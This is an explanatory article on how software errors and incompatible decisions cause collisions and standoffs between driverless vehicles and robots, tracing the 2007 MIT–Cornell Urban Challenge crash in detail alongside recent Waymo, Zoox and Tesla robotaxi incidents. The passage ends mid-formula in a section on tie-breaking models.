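# Accidental collisions and programming errors between autonomous machines

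## How autonomous machines decide, and how accidents between them arise

On December 6, 2025, two empty Waymo driverless taxis made what the company called "minor contact" at low speed during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to Zhou's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (2025). KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) showed that a third Waymo stopped nearby and the three cars blocked the street.

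An autonomous machine is a vehicle, robot or weapon that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements or actions without a person steering each one. Driverless cars are the most familiar kind, but drones, crewless boats, warehouse robots, some satellites and some weapons also qualify. A machine-to-machine collision is physical contact between two or more of these machines. It can happen without anyone intending it and without either machine breaking down. Such collisions are about as old as driverless traffic. In November 2007, eleven full-size robot cars shared a closed course in California for the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven collisions or close calls between them in about six hours.

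### The loop from sensing to acting

Every autonomous machine runs a loop of five steps: sense, track, predict, plan and act. Drones, warehouse robots and cars have different sensors and move differently, but their software performs the same steps. For example, a driverless car might be driving down a city street while another driverless car edges out of a driveway 40 metres ahead.

The sensing step takes in light, laser reflections, radio echoes, satellite positioning signals and the turning of the wheels, and produces raw data in which no objects have yet been identified. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies three-dimensional shape. Cameras supply the colour of traffic lights and the text on signs. Radar measures speed and works through the rain,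 fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. A mistake at this step is a missing reading or a false one. If a hedge hides the second car, every later step works from data that doesn't include it.

Tracking turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a velocity. The software has to settle which readings belong to the same object before it can work out how that object is moving. Cornell University's team wrote this down explicitly for its 2007 car. Let Z stand for the sensor readings so far, N for the assignment of readings to objects, and X for the positions and motions of those objects. Then, as Fletcher and colleagues explain, the task splits in two:

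p(N, X | Z) = p(N | Z) · p(X | N, Z)

The factor p(N | Z) covers how many objects there are and which readings belong to each. The factor p(X | N, Z) covers how the objects move, given that assignment. An error in N therefore causes errors in X, even if the later calculations are correct. The software may report an obstacle that isn't there or list a moving vehicle as stationary. Slow vehicles are especially hard to detect because, as a machine moves, its sensors gradually pick up more of a wall or a parked van, and the changing outline can look like motion. MIT's team set a minimum speed below which its software listed an object as stationary. This reduced false alarms but caused the software to miss slow traffic. In the example, the software might list the car in the driveway as a stationary object.

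The prediction step takes the list of objects, usually with a map, and returns a likely path for each one over the next several seconds. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a prediction error. In Phoenix, on December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly and hit it, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused an injury. Prediction is harder when the other object is also autonomous, because its next move depends on its own forecast of what everyone else will do.

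The planner combines the objects and forecasts with the destination and the traffic rules to produce a trajectory, which is a series of positions with a speed at each. Cornell's planner did this by minimising a score that added penalties for sharp curves, hard acceleration and closeness to obstacles, and subtracted a reward for speed. It ruled out any path that broke a fixed limit, such as the tightest curve the car could drive, and replanned from scratch ten times a second. A planner can make a mistake by choosing a path through space that another vehicle is about to occupy, or by failing to find any path, which leaves the machine stopped where it is.

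Acting, which engineers call control, turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places control between the decision-making software and the vehicle's physical behaviour. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver half the deceleration used in the plan, the car will not end up where the plan predicted. The loop then repeats with new readings.

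Each step relies on the previous step's output being correct, so errors carry through to later steps. The steps can also be poorly matched. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that developers may tune perception to score well on detection tests that have little to do with planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Many developers have responded with end-to-end learning, in which a single model takes in sensor data and returns steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) report in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. They judge that end-to-end systems had begun to outperform separate modules by 2024–2025.

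Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise between separate steps and a single end-to-end model. Its large learned models still produce an explicit list of objects, and a separate layer of software verifies the trajectories the main model generates. Waymo argues against pure end-to-end systems because people cannot easily find out how they reached a decision. The company is defending its own product, but the difficulty is real and matters after an accident. An investigator can check whether a system with separate steps had listed the other car, but a single model may not produce such a list.

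### Two sources of harm

Machines can cause harm together even when each does what it was designed to do. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety engineering tools assume accidents begin with a part that fails, while a growing number of losses involve parts that all work as intended but are dangerous together. Her cases come mainly from chemical plants and oil rigs. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, make the same observation about roads, blaming "locally reasonable yet jointly incompatible decisions". For example, two driverless cars approaching a junction without traffic lights can each plan a sensible path, but the paths cross at the same spot at the same moment. If separate safety software in each car then takes over, the cars may avoid the crash but end up deadlocked, each waiting for the other to move.

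Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, deliberately produced a failure of this type. They trained one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Another model described street scenes to both copies, which then chose their actions. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each copy followed its own rule, so the experiment shows that testing each machine alone can miss the danger entirely. It doesn't show how often real cars would clash, because the researchers chose opposing rules and a language model in a simulated scene is very different from a car's control software.

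People who come to help can also overlook how the machines affect one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, has published a commentary on robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may need to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the company's remote assistance system treats every car as independent.

Harm can also come from an error inside one machine, in which case the other machine, or a pedestrian, may do everything right and still get hit. Many accidents have both causes, including the 2007 collision between the MIT and Cornell cars, which involved incompatible assumptions and a software bug.

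### Three kinds of software error

A programming error, or bug, is code that does not do what its designers meant it to do. Suppose a warehouse robot has four distance scanners, and its designers want it to stop if any of them detects an obstacle. The programmer writes a loop that checks only the first three scanners. The fourth is at the back, so the robot does not stop when it reverses toward another robot, and the two collide.

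In a specification error, by contrast, the code does exactly what the designers meant, but what they meant was wrong or left out a case. For example, a delivery robot might be programmed to stop whenever something stands within a metre of its front. If a pedestrian pauses in front of it at a level crossing, the code implements this rule correctly and the robot stops on the rails.

The third kind of error occurs in learned models, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The model produces a wrong output in a situation that its training did not prepare it for. For example, a drone's camera model trained to recognise other aircraft from photographs taken against blue sky might fail to detect a white drone over a snowfield. The code contains no mistake, and the designers' instruction to detect all aircraft was correct.

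Bugs and specification errors need different remedies. Engineers can find a bug by comparing the code with the specification, but they can't find a specification error this way, because the code matches the faulty specification. Leveson holds that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, which either rest on false or incomplete assumptions about how the system operates or fail to provide for some conditions. The works she cites for this date from 1992 and 2012, before learned models took over much of driving, so the proportion may well have changed since.

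A learned model often has no line of code to correct, so developers have to find or create the missing examples and train it again. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that a model that learns by imitating human drivers can struggle with rare events because its training recordings contain so few of them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate", meaning they produce confident output with no basis in fact.

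There is no sharp line between a specification error and an unsafe combination. One could say that the designers of both cars at the junction made a specification error by leaving out the case where their car meets the other. Asking who could have fixed the problem helps to distinguish the two. A manufacturer can correct its own specification, but a rule about who goes first works only if both machines follow it.

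### Accidents, attacks and the word "conflict"

All of this concerns accidents, in which nobody intends the harm. If someone broadcasts false satellite positioning signals and makes one drone fly into another, that is an attack, even though the software may fail in the same way it would by chance. A weapon that hits the target its operator selected does intended harm, but if its tracking software mistakes an ambulance for a tank, the resulting strike is an accident.

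In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort the risks of AI in a similar way. Their categories are misuse, where a user wants the harm; misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; "mistakes", where the system causes harm without knowing that it goes against that intent; and "structural risks", where harm arises among several parties and no single one is at fault. Mistakes correspond fairly well to an error in one machine, and structural risks to an unsafe combination. The researchers expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically, because no adversary is working against it. They think structural risks are much harder for a developer to address, since the remedy often lies in new norms or institutions. However, they are concerned with harm on the scale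 of humanity, and a method that prevents catastrophes of that size may still leave many collisions.

"Conflict" has two senses that are easily confused. A path conflict occurs when the planned paths of two machines would put them in the same space at the same time. An armed conflict is a fight between people or states. Wang and colleagues write of trajectories that conflict at a junction, while Hammond and colleagues use the word only when parties with different goals fail to cooperate, from lawsuits to war. If two cars share the goal of avoiding a crash but crash anyway, Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, not conflict.

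The difference matters most for armed machines. One argument is that if two military drones have conflicting paths and collide, the states that own them could start fighting. For that to happen, people would have to learn of the collision, form a view of what caused it and choose a response. Anyone making this argument needs separate evidence for each of these steps.

### Stopping distance

Whether a path conflict ends in contact depends partly on room. A vehicle at speed v covers a distance v·t during its reaction time t, before the brakes take hold, and a further v²/(2a) while it slows at a steady rate a. Its stopping distance is

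d = v·t + v²/(2a)

An autonomous machine's reaction time, t, runs from the first usable sensor reading until the brakes take effect, and may include several passes through the loop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², a vehicle travels 7.5 m before it begins to slow and 18.75 m while it brakes, about 26 m in all. Two such vehicles meeting head-on need about 52 m between them to stop before colliding.

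Speed matters most in the formula. At 30 m/s the same vehicle needs 90 m, more than three times the distance it needs at 15 m/s, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. Halving the braking to 3 m/s², as a slippery road might, raises the distance at 15 m/s to 45 m. Each extra tenth of a second spent on tracking or prediction adds 1.5 m at that speed.

The head-on case also gives a numerical example of an unsafe combination. Suppose each car's planner keeps 26 m of clear road ahead, which is enough to stop for any stationary obstacle. Two of these cars round a bend and detect each other at 40 m. Each has more room than its own rule requires, but together they need about 52 m, 12 m more than they have. If both react at once, each travels 20 m and is still moving at nearly 9 m/s when they collide.

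A correct reaction can also come too late on real streets. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica braked from about 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to under 6 mph but still struck a child who had stepped into the street, causing minor injuries, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. With the reaction time and braking assumed here, a full stop from 17 mph takes almost 9 m. In the 2007 race, MIT's car, Talos, was steering around another car, Caroline, which its software listed as stationary although it was creeping towards Talos. Talos began an emergency stop when its planned path closed, but Fletcher and colleagues report that its momentum and Caroline's forward movement made the cars collide anyway.

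## The MIT–Cornell collision of 2007, step by step

About an hour and a half after its collision with Caroline, Talos hit another driverless car, Cornell University's Skynet. Both cars were moving at roughly walking pace, suffered minor scrapes, and finished the race. The two teams then pooled their logs, so Fletcher and colleagues could trace the collision through the software of both cars.

### The race

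The Urban Challenge course followed the streets of a closed air force base in Victorville. Each car had to cover 60 miles in three missions while obeying the California traffic code. DARPA's staff drove Ford Tauruses around the course as extra traffic. A human driver in a chase car followed each robot and could pause it by radio or, in an emergency, kill its engine.

Talos was in both of the race's collisions between robots and in three of the five close calls. The safety system contributed to one of the other two close calls. DARPA paused a robot called Knight Rider just after it changed lanes, expecting the robot behind it, Ben, to drive past in the other lane. But Ben had already begun to move into Knight Rider's lane, so DARPA had to pause Ben too to prevent a crash.

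### Skynet's phantom obstacle

Skynet reached the junction first. Its software estimated the lane's position by joining DARPA's GPS waypoints with straight lines and widening the result into a polygon, and the planner normally had to keep the car inside it. This worked well on straight roads, but on the sharp turn at this junction the polygon left out much of the real lane, and concrete barriers on the right took up a large part of what remained.

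The gap was so tight that small changes in the sensor data could make it appear closed. Cornell's tracking software used random sampling to decide which readings belonged to which object, so the apparent edge of a barrier shifted slightly from one planning cycle to the next. When the gap appeared closed, the planner found no path and the car braked. Usually the path reappeared a cycle or two later. The barriers also made errors more likely, because Skynet's lasers and radars produced more false detections within 1.5 m of an obstacle.

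Then the tracking software assigned some readings wrongly and listed a phantom obstacle, an object that wasn't there, partway into the lane. Skynet braked hard. The software took about two seconds to gather enough evidence to delete the phantom, and the planner adjusted for the phantom long enough to declare the lane blocked.

That set off blockage recovery, a routine Cornell had written for getting past roadblocks. If the car stayed stuck, the routine gradually relaxed the planner's restrictions, such as staying within lane boundaries and avoiding small obstacles. Skynet first backed up towards the stop line by between one and three car lengths (the study gives both figures). It drove forward, lost its path again and dropped the lane boundary restriction, but the barriers still blocked the way. Cornell had ruled out a second reverse at this stage to keep the car from going back and forth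 forever, so Skynet waited in the junction while a timer ran. Then another small change in the sensor data reopened the path, and Skynet drove forward just as Talos was passing on its left.

Skynet's planner did not account for Talos. The part that monitored other traffic excluded Talos because it was outside the lane polygon. The part that calculated the path considered only obstacles that constrained that path, and Talos was not yet in the way. Skynet's side-facing lasers scanned in a vertical plane, so they gave a poor estimate of Talos's position and no estimate of its speed. The software began to track Talos as a moving object only about a second before contact, when Talos came into view of the front lasers. By then Skynet was between a barrier and Talos.

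### Talos's route past the chase car

Talos should have been waiting behind Skynet's chase car, but a programming error in its map let it pass. MIT's software represented lanes as valleys cut through high ground, where height represented the penalty for driving there. This often left a ridge between neighbouring lanes, which the code then levelled. Shortly before this junction, two lanes merged into one. The code correctly stopped drawing the second lane, but it kept levelling the ground beside the first. This made the road in the map 3 m too wide on the left, so the planner was able to plot a route past the chase car.

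*A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, MIT's paper on Talos (Leonard, How and colleagues), adds that the software interpreted the chase car as a fixed roadside object, such as a tree or barrier.

Skynet reversed onto the spot at the stop line that Talos was heading for, and Talos stopped beside the chase car. Skynet then moved forward, and Talos drove up to the line. Talos's software checked for traffic from the left, found none and moved the car's next target to the far side of the junction.

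Outside junctions, MIT's software kept Talos several car lengths behind a vehicle blocking its lane. MIT didn't apply this rule inside junctions because it assumed that obstacles there would be signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees. This was a specification error, because it ignored the possibility of a car stuck in the junction. Talos planned a path that passed Skynet on the left and then cut back to the right, close in front of it.

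### The last second

Skynet moved off at about 1.5 m/s. Talos's software reported an object as moving only if its speed was above 3.0 m/s, so it kept listing Skynet as a cluster of stationary objects and did not predict Skynet's path. It would have marked the road ahead of a vehicle above that speed as off limits.

| Time relative to contact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 s before | Skynet's software begins tracking Talos as a moving object |
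| 0.55 s before | Skynet's advance cuts off Talos's planned path, and Talos's planner calls for an emergency stop |
| About 0.5 s before | Talos is too close for Skynet's sensors to measure; Skynet's software assumes that it keeps its speed and heading |
| 0.40 s before | Talos is coasting, and DARPA pauses it |
| Contact | Talos is moving at 1.5 m/s |
| 0.75 s after | Talos comes to rest |

Talos was travelling at about 2 m/s. With braking of 6 m/s², as in the earlier stopping-distance example, it would need only 0.33 m to stop once its brakes took hold. A reaction time of half a second adds another metre, for a total of 1.33 m. Talos could cover at most about 1.1 m in the 0.55 s before contact, so even at walking pace the delay before braking used up most of the available room.

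The steering made things worse because MIT's emergency plan combined the hardest possible braking with the steering from the last workable path, which curved right, towards Skynet. The planner also kept treating the lane boundary to Talos's left as a firm limit, although there was open road beyond it. Fletcher and colleagues recommend that an emergency planner rank its constraints, so that avoiding a collision comes before staying in the lane.

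### Removing one fault at a time

Just after the race, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said officials had not determined which team was at fault, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). MIT News' *MIT finishes fourth in DARPA challenge for robotic vehicles* reported that the organisers deemed the collision a "no-fault accident". The joint study doesn't assign blame either, but it works out what would have happened if one thing had been different.

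If Skynet had driven faster than 3.0 m/s, Talos's software would have listed it as moving, and Talos would have yielded. Some evidence for this comes from half an hour earlier, when Talos braked and turned hard to avoid a robot called Odin without any help from DARPA.

If Skynet had stayed still, Talos would have completed its pass, as it did with other stationary objects all day. Without the map error, Talos would have queued behind the chase car and never drawn level with Skynet.

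Each of these changes would have prevented the collision, so no single fault was enough to cause it. The rest of the race supports this, since Talos drove among human-driven cars for hours with the same speed threshold, and Skynet went into blockage recovery ten times but had only one collision. The teams reached these conclusions by reasoning from the code and logs, without rerunning the encounter. The conclusion about the map error is the most secure, because the lane would have been too narrow for Talos to pass. The other two depend more on how each planner would have reacted over the next few seconds.

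MIT might have found the problem before the race. Its simulator tested Talos among vehicles that followed preset paths, and such vehicles would not stop for a phantom obstacle, reverse and set off again. The team discussed running the software against a copy of itself but decided that it didn't have time. Leonard and colleagues say that the test "would have been quite useful", since Talos generally coped with human drivers but had trouble with other robots at low speed.

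### False alarms and missed objects

Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors. They treat the map error separately and say the other six reflect "hard trade-offs" in perception and planning. The speed threshold is the clearest example of these trade-offs.

MIT's software originally classified any object of about the right size as a car. This produced many false detections in cluttered streets, and later parts of the software relied too heavily on the labels. In one mission, sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of another vehicle at a junction. When the software detected the vehicle again, it assigned a new identification number, so the vehicle appeared to have only just arrived and Talos went ahead of it out of turn. MIT then dropped the "car" category and sorted objects only into moving and stationary.

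Talos's changing view of stationary objects still caused false alarms. For example, a patch of wall seen through a narrow gap could look like a vehicle travelling in the opposite direction. MIT chose the high threshold of 3.0 m/s to suppress these false alarms.

A simple model shows why MIT couldn't just lower the threshold. Suppose that each speed measurement equals the true speed v plus a random error e, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. With a threshold of τ,

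false alarm rate = P(|e| > τ)

miss rate = P(|v + e| < τ)

The table gives the results for a car moving at Skynet's 1.5 m/s. The values of σ are invented for illustration.

| Error σ | Threshold τ | Stationary objects reported as moving | Car at 1.5 m/s missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 0.3% | 93% |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 32% | 30% |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.1% | 5% |

Talos's tracking software ran 15 times a second. With 50 stationary objects in view, cutting the threshold from 3.0 to 1.0 m/s would raise false alarms from about 2 to almost 240 per second. Real software can combine several measurements to reduce the error, but this takes time. More accurate measurements are a better remedy because they reduce both kinds of mistake at once, as the last row shows.

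Cornell's software had the opposite weakness in handling the same noisy data. It sometimes grouped readings into objects that didn't exist, and the phantom object in Skynet's lane was one of these.

False alarms can also hurt people. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that hard braking by robotaxis from the American company Zoox had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. In one of the incidents that led to a recall in March 2025, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to NHTSA's chronology. This was an overreaction to a real cyclist rather than a phantom, but needless braking endangers whoever is behind in either case.

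Lane boundaries involve a similar trade-off. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into the correct lane quickly, partly because one qualifying test required them to merge near oncoming traffic. The road at the collision site was one-way, but both planners still put great weight on being in the correct lane. But leaving the lane has its own risks. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

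The cars' own designers chose the term "trade-off", which fairly describes the threshold and the lane boundaries but fits some of the other faults less well. MIT's assumption that anything stationary in a junction was a fixed object was a plain omission. Cornell's straight-line lane polygon looks more like a shortcut than a hard choice, since a curve through the same waypoints might have left Skynet more room.

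### The same fault with Caroline

The earlier collision, with the German car Caroline, happened in an open area without marked lanes. Caroline was creeping, but Talos's software listed it as stationary because its speed, stopping and starting "fell into a difficult region for our software", as Leonard and colleagues write.

The German team's paper, *Caroline* (2014), reports that Caroline's software treated the situation as a field of obstacles, and that the car tried to pass Talos by pulling to its own right. Talos was trying to pass on its left, which is the same side when two cars face each other, so each swerved into the other's path. The collision twisted the rod that carried Caroline's laser scanners, and DARPA retired Caroline from the race.

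Talos's software had a related problem with cars that stopped at junctions. To determine whether Talos could go, it estimated when an approaching car would arrive by dividing the car's distance by its closing speed. When a car stopped, its closing speed fell to zero and the estimate became infinite, so the software treated the way as clear. This happened with Odin and again with Ben, late in the race. Both times Talos set off, and then the other robot did too. Ben moved so slowly that Talos's software listed it as a stationary object.

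### What later designs changed

Later sensors and software have largely dealt with the slow-object problem. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of lidar that directly measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the sensor. Most of the team work for Aeva, which makes the sensor. Ordinary lidar, like the kind on Talos, estimates speed by comparing successive scans, which can cause errors when its view of a wall changes. With the new sensor, a simple detector without machine learning can use a speed threshold of 0.7 m/s, less than half Skynet's speed.

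This lidar measures only motion along its line of sight, so it can miss sideways motion, which matters when one car passes another. If the sensor is 2 m to the side of the middle of a 5 m car moving forward at 1.5 m/s, it measures about 1.2 m/s at the car's two ends and zero in the middle. The speed at the ends is above the threshold, so the detector could pick up the motion. From 10 m to the side, the sensor measures less than 0.4 m/s even at the ends, and the detector would miss the motion.

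Software that learns to recognise vehicles by their shape can fill this gap because it doesn't need them to be moving. Narasimhan and colleagues report that their learned detectors also cover stationary and slow objects. MIT abandoned shape recognition in 2007, but it has since become far better. When the MIT and Cornell teams ran a vehicle detector of that period on Talos's recordings, it found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and also mistook trees for vehicles.

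Some systems have replaced the single fixed threshold. *CAOS-SLAM* (2026), which describes software that builds maps from camera images, uses a threshold that rises from 0.15 m/s for near objects to 0.40 m/s for distant ones, where the measurements are noisier. It also checks how far each object has shifted, because noise can hide a slow object's speed even when the object has moved a significant distance. Skynet was moving at ten times the lower threshold. However, a false alarm is much less serious in a map than in a moving car. *Radar Velocity Transformer* (2025) reports that fixed thresholds often produce false alarms because radar readings are noisy, and that a learned model separates moving from stationary objects more accurately.

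Developers can now also run the test that MIT skipped. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a tool that searches for simulated encounters in which driverless cars hit each other. EVITA produced 53 collisions, 14 of them distinct, with Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. An earlier tool, DoppelTest, produced 30 collisions, of which 4 were distinct.

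Predicting what a slow or stopped vehicle will do next remains difficult. Fletcher and colleagues note that even perfect detection gives only a vehicle's current motion, so a planner must either leave a large gap or use other information, such as a radio message from the other car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found a fault much like Skynet's in Autoware, an open-source driving system. When the Autoware car had the right of way, it reacted to an aggressive driver only once the driver entered its path, which led to several crashes in testing.

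An empty Zoox robotaxi made a related mistake in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A passenger car was edging into the road from the side, and the robotaxi slowed and steered right, expecting the car to keep going. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it (Carrier Management, 2025). Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* attributes the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could occur at speeds above 40 mph. According to NHTSA, the recall covered up to 270 of Zoox's driving systems, and the company had updated all the affected driverless vehicles on public roads by April 17.

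## Two machines that cannot settle who goes first

Predicting what a stopped vehicle will do is even harder when it is also waiting for the other vehicle to move. A stationary car may be letting others pass, or it may be about to set off. Human drivers often settle who goes first with eye contact or body language, as Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou after the San Francisco contact of December 2025. Driverless cars have to work it out from motion. They block the road if both wait, and may touch if each takes the other's pause as a chance to go.

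### Contacts at walking pace

The clearest account of a collision between two robotaxis concerns two Waymos at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport on July 30, 2025. Teslarati's *Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (2025) describes a video in which the front driver's side of one car rests against the front passenger door of the other. Waymo told the site that both cars were empty, that they collided at low speed, and that it was still investigating the cause.

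Waymo's crash report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Report 30270-11424* (2025), very probably describes the same event. The public copy omits the day and the name of the site, but the month, the city and the points of contact match. The filing gives the time as 1:27 pm, however, while LatestLY's *Waymo Crash in US* (2025) puts the contact between 3 and 4 pm.

According to the filing, the two cars were parked in neighbouring stalls. The right-hand car reversed out and stopped, ready to drive forward and to the left. While it was stopped, the left-hand car began to reverse. The right-hand car then drove forward, and its front left corner hit the side of the left-hand car at 5 mph (about 2 m/s). Both cars were in autonomous mode, and both needed a tow.

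The filing describes only the cars' movements, so the cause has to be inferred. When the left-hand car began to reverse, the other car was standing still, and the space behind may have looked free. The right-hand car's move is harder to explain, because it drove towards a car that was already moving. Its planner may have set the move before the tracking software detected that the left-hand car had started, or its software may have predicted that the left-hand car would stop.

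Two Waymos can also collide for reasons unrelated to who goes first. In Mesa, Arizona, in June 2025, a passenger opened the front door of a moving Waymo as it passed a stopped one, and the door hit the stopped car's mirror, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11224* (2025). Waymo (2025) lists another crash between two of its cars in which one was in a parking space.

On December 27, 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a pavement delivery robot operated by Serve Robotics in Los Angeles. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the robot crossing a street at night. The robot reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct its line and started towards the ramp. The Waymo, which was turning right, then drove into it. Waymo said its car had braked hard and was moving at 4 mph on impact.

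NHTSA's *Report 30270-9560* (2025), filed by Waymo on what appears to be the same collision, adds that the robot was crossing against a red hand signal. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane, the Waymo began to turn into the rightmost lane, and the robot then set off again across the Waymo's path. The filing lists damage to both machines, whereas TechCrunch reported none.

Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly classified the robot as an inanimate object. This classification affects how the car drives, because Waymo programs its cars to be more cautious around pedestrians, especially children. Serve did not say how its robot had classified the Waymo. It said that a remote supervisor was in control of the robot, which was its normal practice at road crossings. If the supervisor was steering, only the car was choosing its own movements, so this was not strictly a collision between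 autonomous machines.

"Inanimate" was accurate, but it is a poor guide to what a delivery robot will do next, because it also covers objects that can't move themselves, such as litter bins. For prediction, the useful distinction is whether an object can move itself. Talos's software failed to make that distinction when it grouped Skynet with the walls and trees. The parallel may go no further, because Waymo hasn't said that its software expected the robot to stay where it was.

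It is less clear how the cars in San Francisco came to touch. Waymo said the manoeuvre was a multi-point turn but did not identify an error, and the bystander's video begins after the contact. Landymore, in *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo*, infers that one car was turning round when the other hit it. Zhou writes that one of the cars was apparently pulling out of a driveway. Both could be right, since a car can use a driveway to turn round.

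Landymore reports that during the blockage that followed, an employee had to climb into the sideways car and back it up by hand, and that the other car then started to drive itself away but stopped again. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* speculates that the blockage may have occurred because Waymo programs its cars to wait for an employee after any contact. This is plausible given the procedure Waymo has described to TechCrunch, in which the car alerts a remote team that reviews the scene and sends someone if necessary.

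Banafa blamed excess caution, telling Zhou that in tight spots it "can lead to indecision or minor bumps". Landymore instead suspected a recent change that made Waymo's cars more aggressive. Neither had data from inside the cars. Caution could explain how long the street stayed blocked, but nothing published so far shows that it caused the contact.

### Standoffs in Austin

The cases above all involve Waymo's own reports or statements, but the only evidence for two standoffs in Austin, Texas, in autumn 2026 comes from bystanders and passengers.

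In October, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on in a narrow street lined with parked cars, and a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built driverless taxi, got caught in the jam. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that, according to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward, the Cybercab tried reversing to make room, and several attempts failed to clear the street. Herger (2026) posted the same video in *First Robotaxi Triell* and argues that developers trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and that the cars now meet robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. He may be right, but the video can't confirm it because it shows where the cars went, not what their software predicted. Neither report includes a statement from any of the three companies.

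On November 3, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted photographs of it boxed in between two Waymos. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that, according to Dowling, one Waymo had turned right "directly into the wrong lane" and the other had come up from behind. This account relies on the passenger's photographs and posts, and again includes no comment from the companies. If it is correct, one Waymo caused the problem by making a driving error, and the other then blocked the Cybercab from behind.

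A near miss in Austin the previous February was similar. A passenger in a Tesla robotaxi posted a video in which a Waymo turns onto the road and appears to cross the yellow lines, and credited the Tesla with avoiding a crash. Waymo had not commented when Benzinga's *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (2026) appeared. In both cases the person blaming the Waymo was riding in a competitor's car, and no filing or log has come out to check the story against.

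快科技 reports that Austin was the only city where all three companies ran driverless taxis at the time, and it expects more standoffs as the fleets grow. If cars meet more or less at random, doubling every fleet roughly quadruples the number of encounters between robotaxis.

### Why identical rules cannot break a tie

A simple model shows why two machines get stuck even when both can see perfectly well. Two identical cars face a gap that only one of them can use. Time runs in rounds, and in each round each car goes with probability p or waits, independently of the other. Three things can happen:

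- both go, with probability p², and they collide
- exactly one goes, with probability 2p(1 − p), and the tie is over
- neither goes, with probability (1 − p)², and another round begins

A round therefore ends the matter, one way or the other, with probability p² + 2p(1 − p) = 2p − p². Dividing the chance of a collision by this gives the chance that the cars collide before one gets through:

P(collision) = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

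The average number of rounds is

E(rounds) = 1 / (2p − p²)

| Chance of going in each round, p | Chance of collision | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 1.0 |

Multiplying the formulas for the risk and the wait gives 1/(2 − p)², which stays close to one quarter when p is small. So no value of p makes both small, and for cautious cars, halving the risk roughly doubles the wait.

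A fixed rule is the same model with p set to 0 or 1. If both cars always wait, neither ever moves, and if both always go, they collide in the first round. A more elaborate rule doesn't help if both cars run it on mirror-image inputs, because they will compute the same result. If the rule is to wait three seconds and then go, they collide three seconds later. On a real street the inputs are never exactly alike, and a slight difference in sensor noise or arrival time will often break the tie, but the designers can't control when that happens or which car goes first.

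The tie disappears once the cars differ. If one goes with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, the chance of a collision becomes

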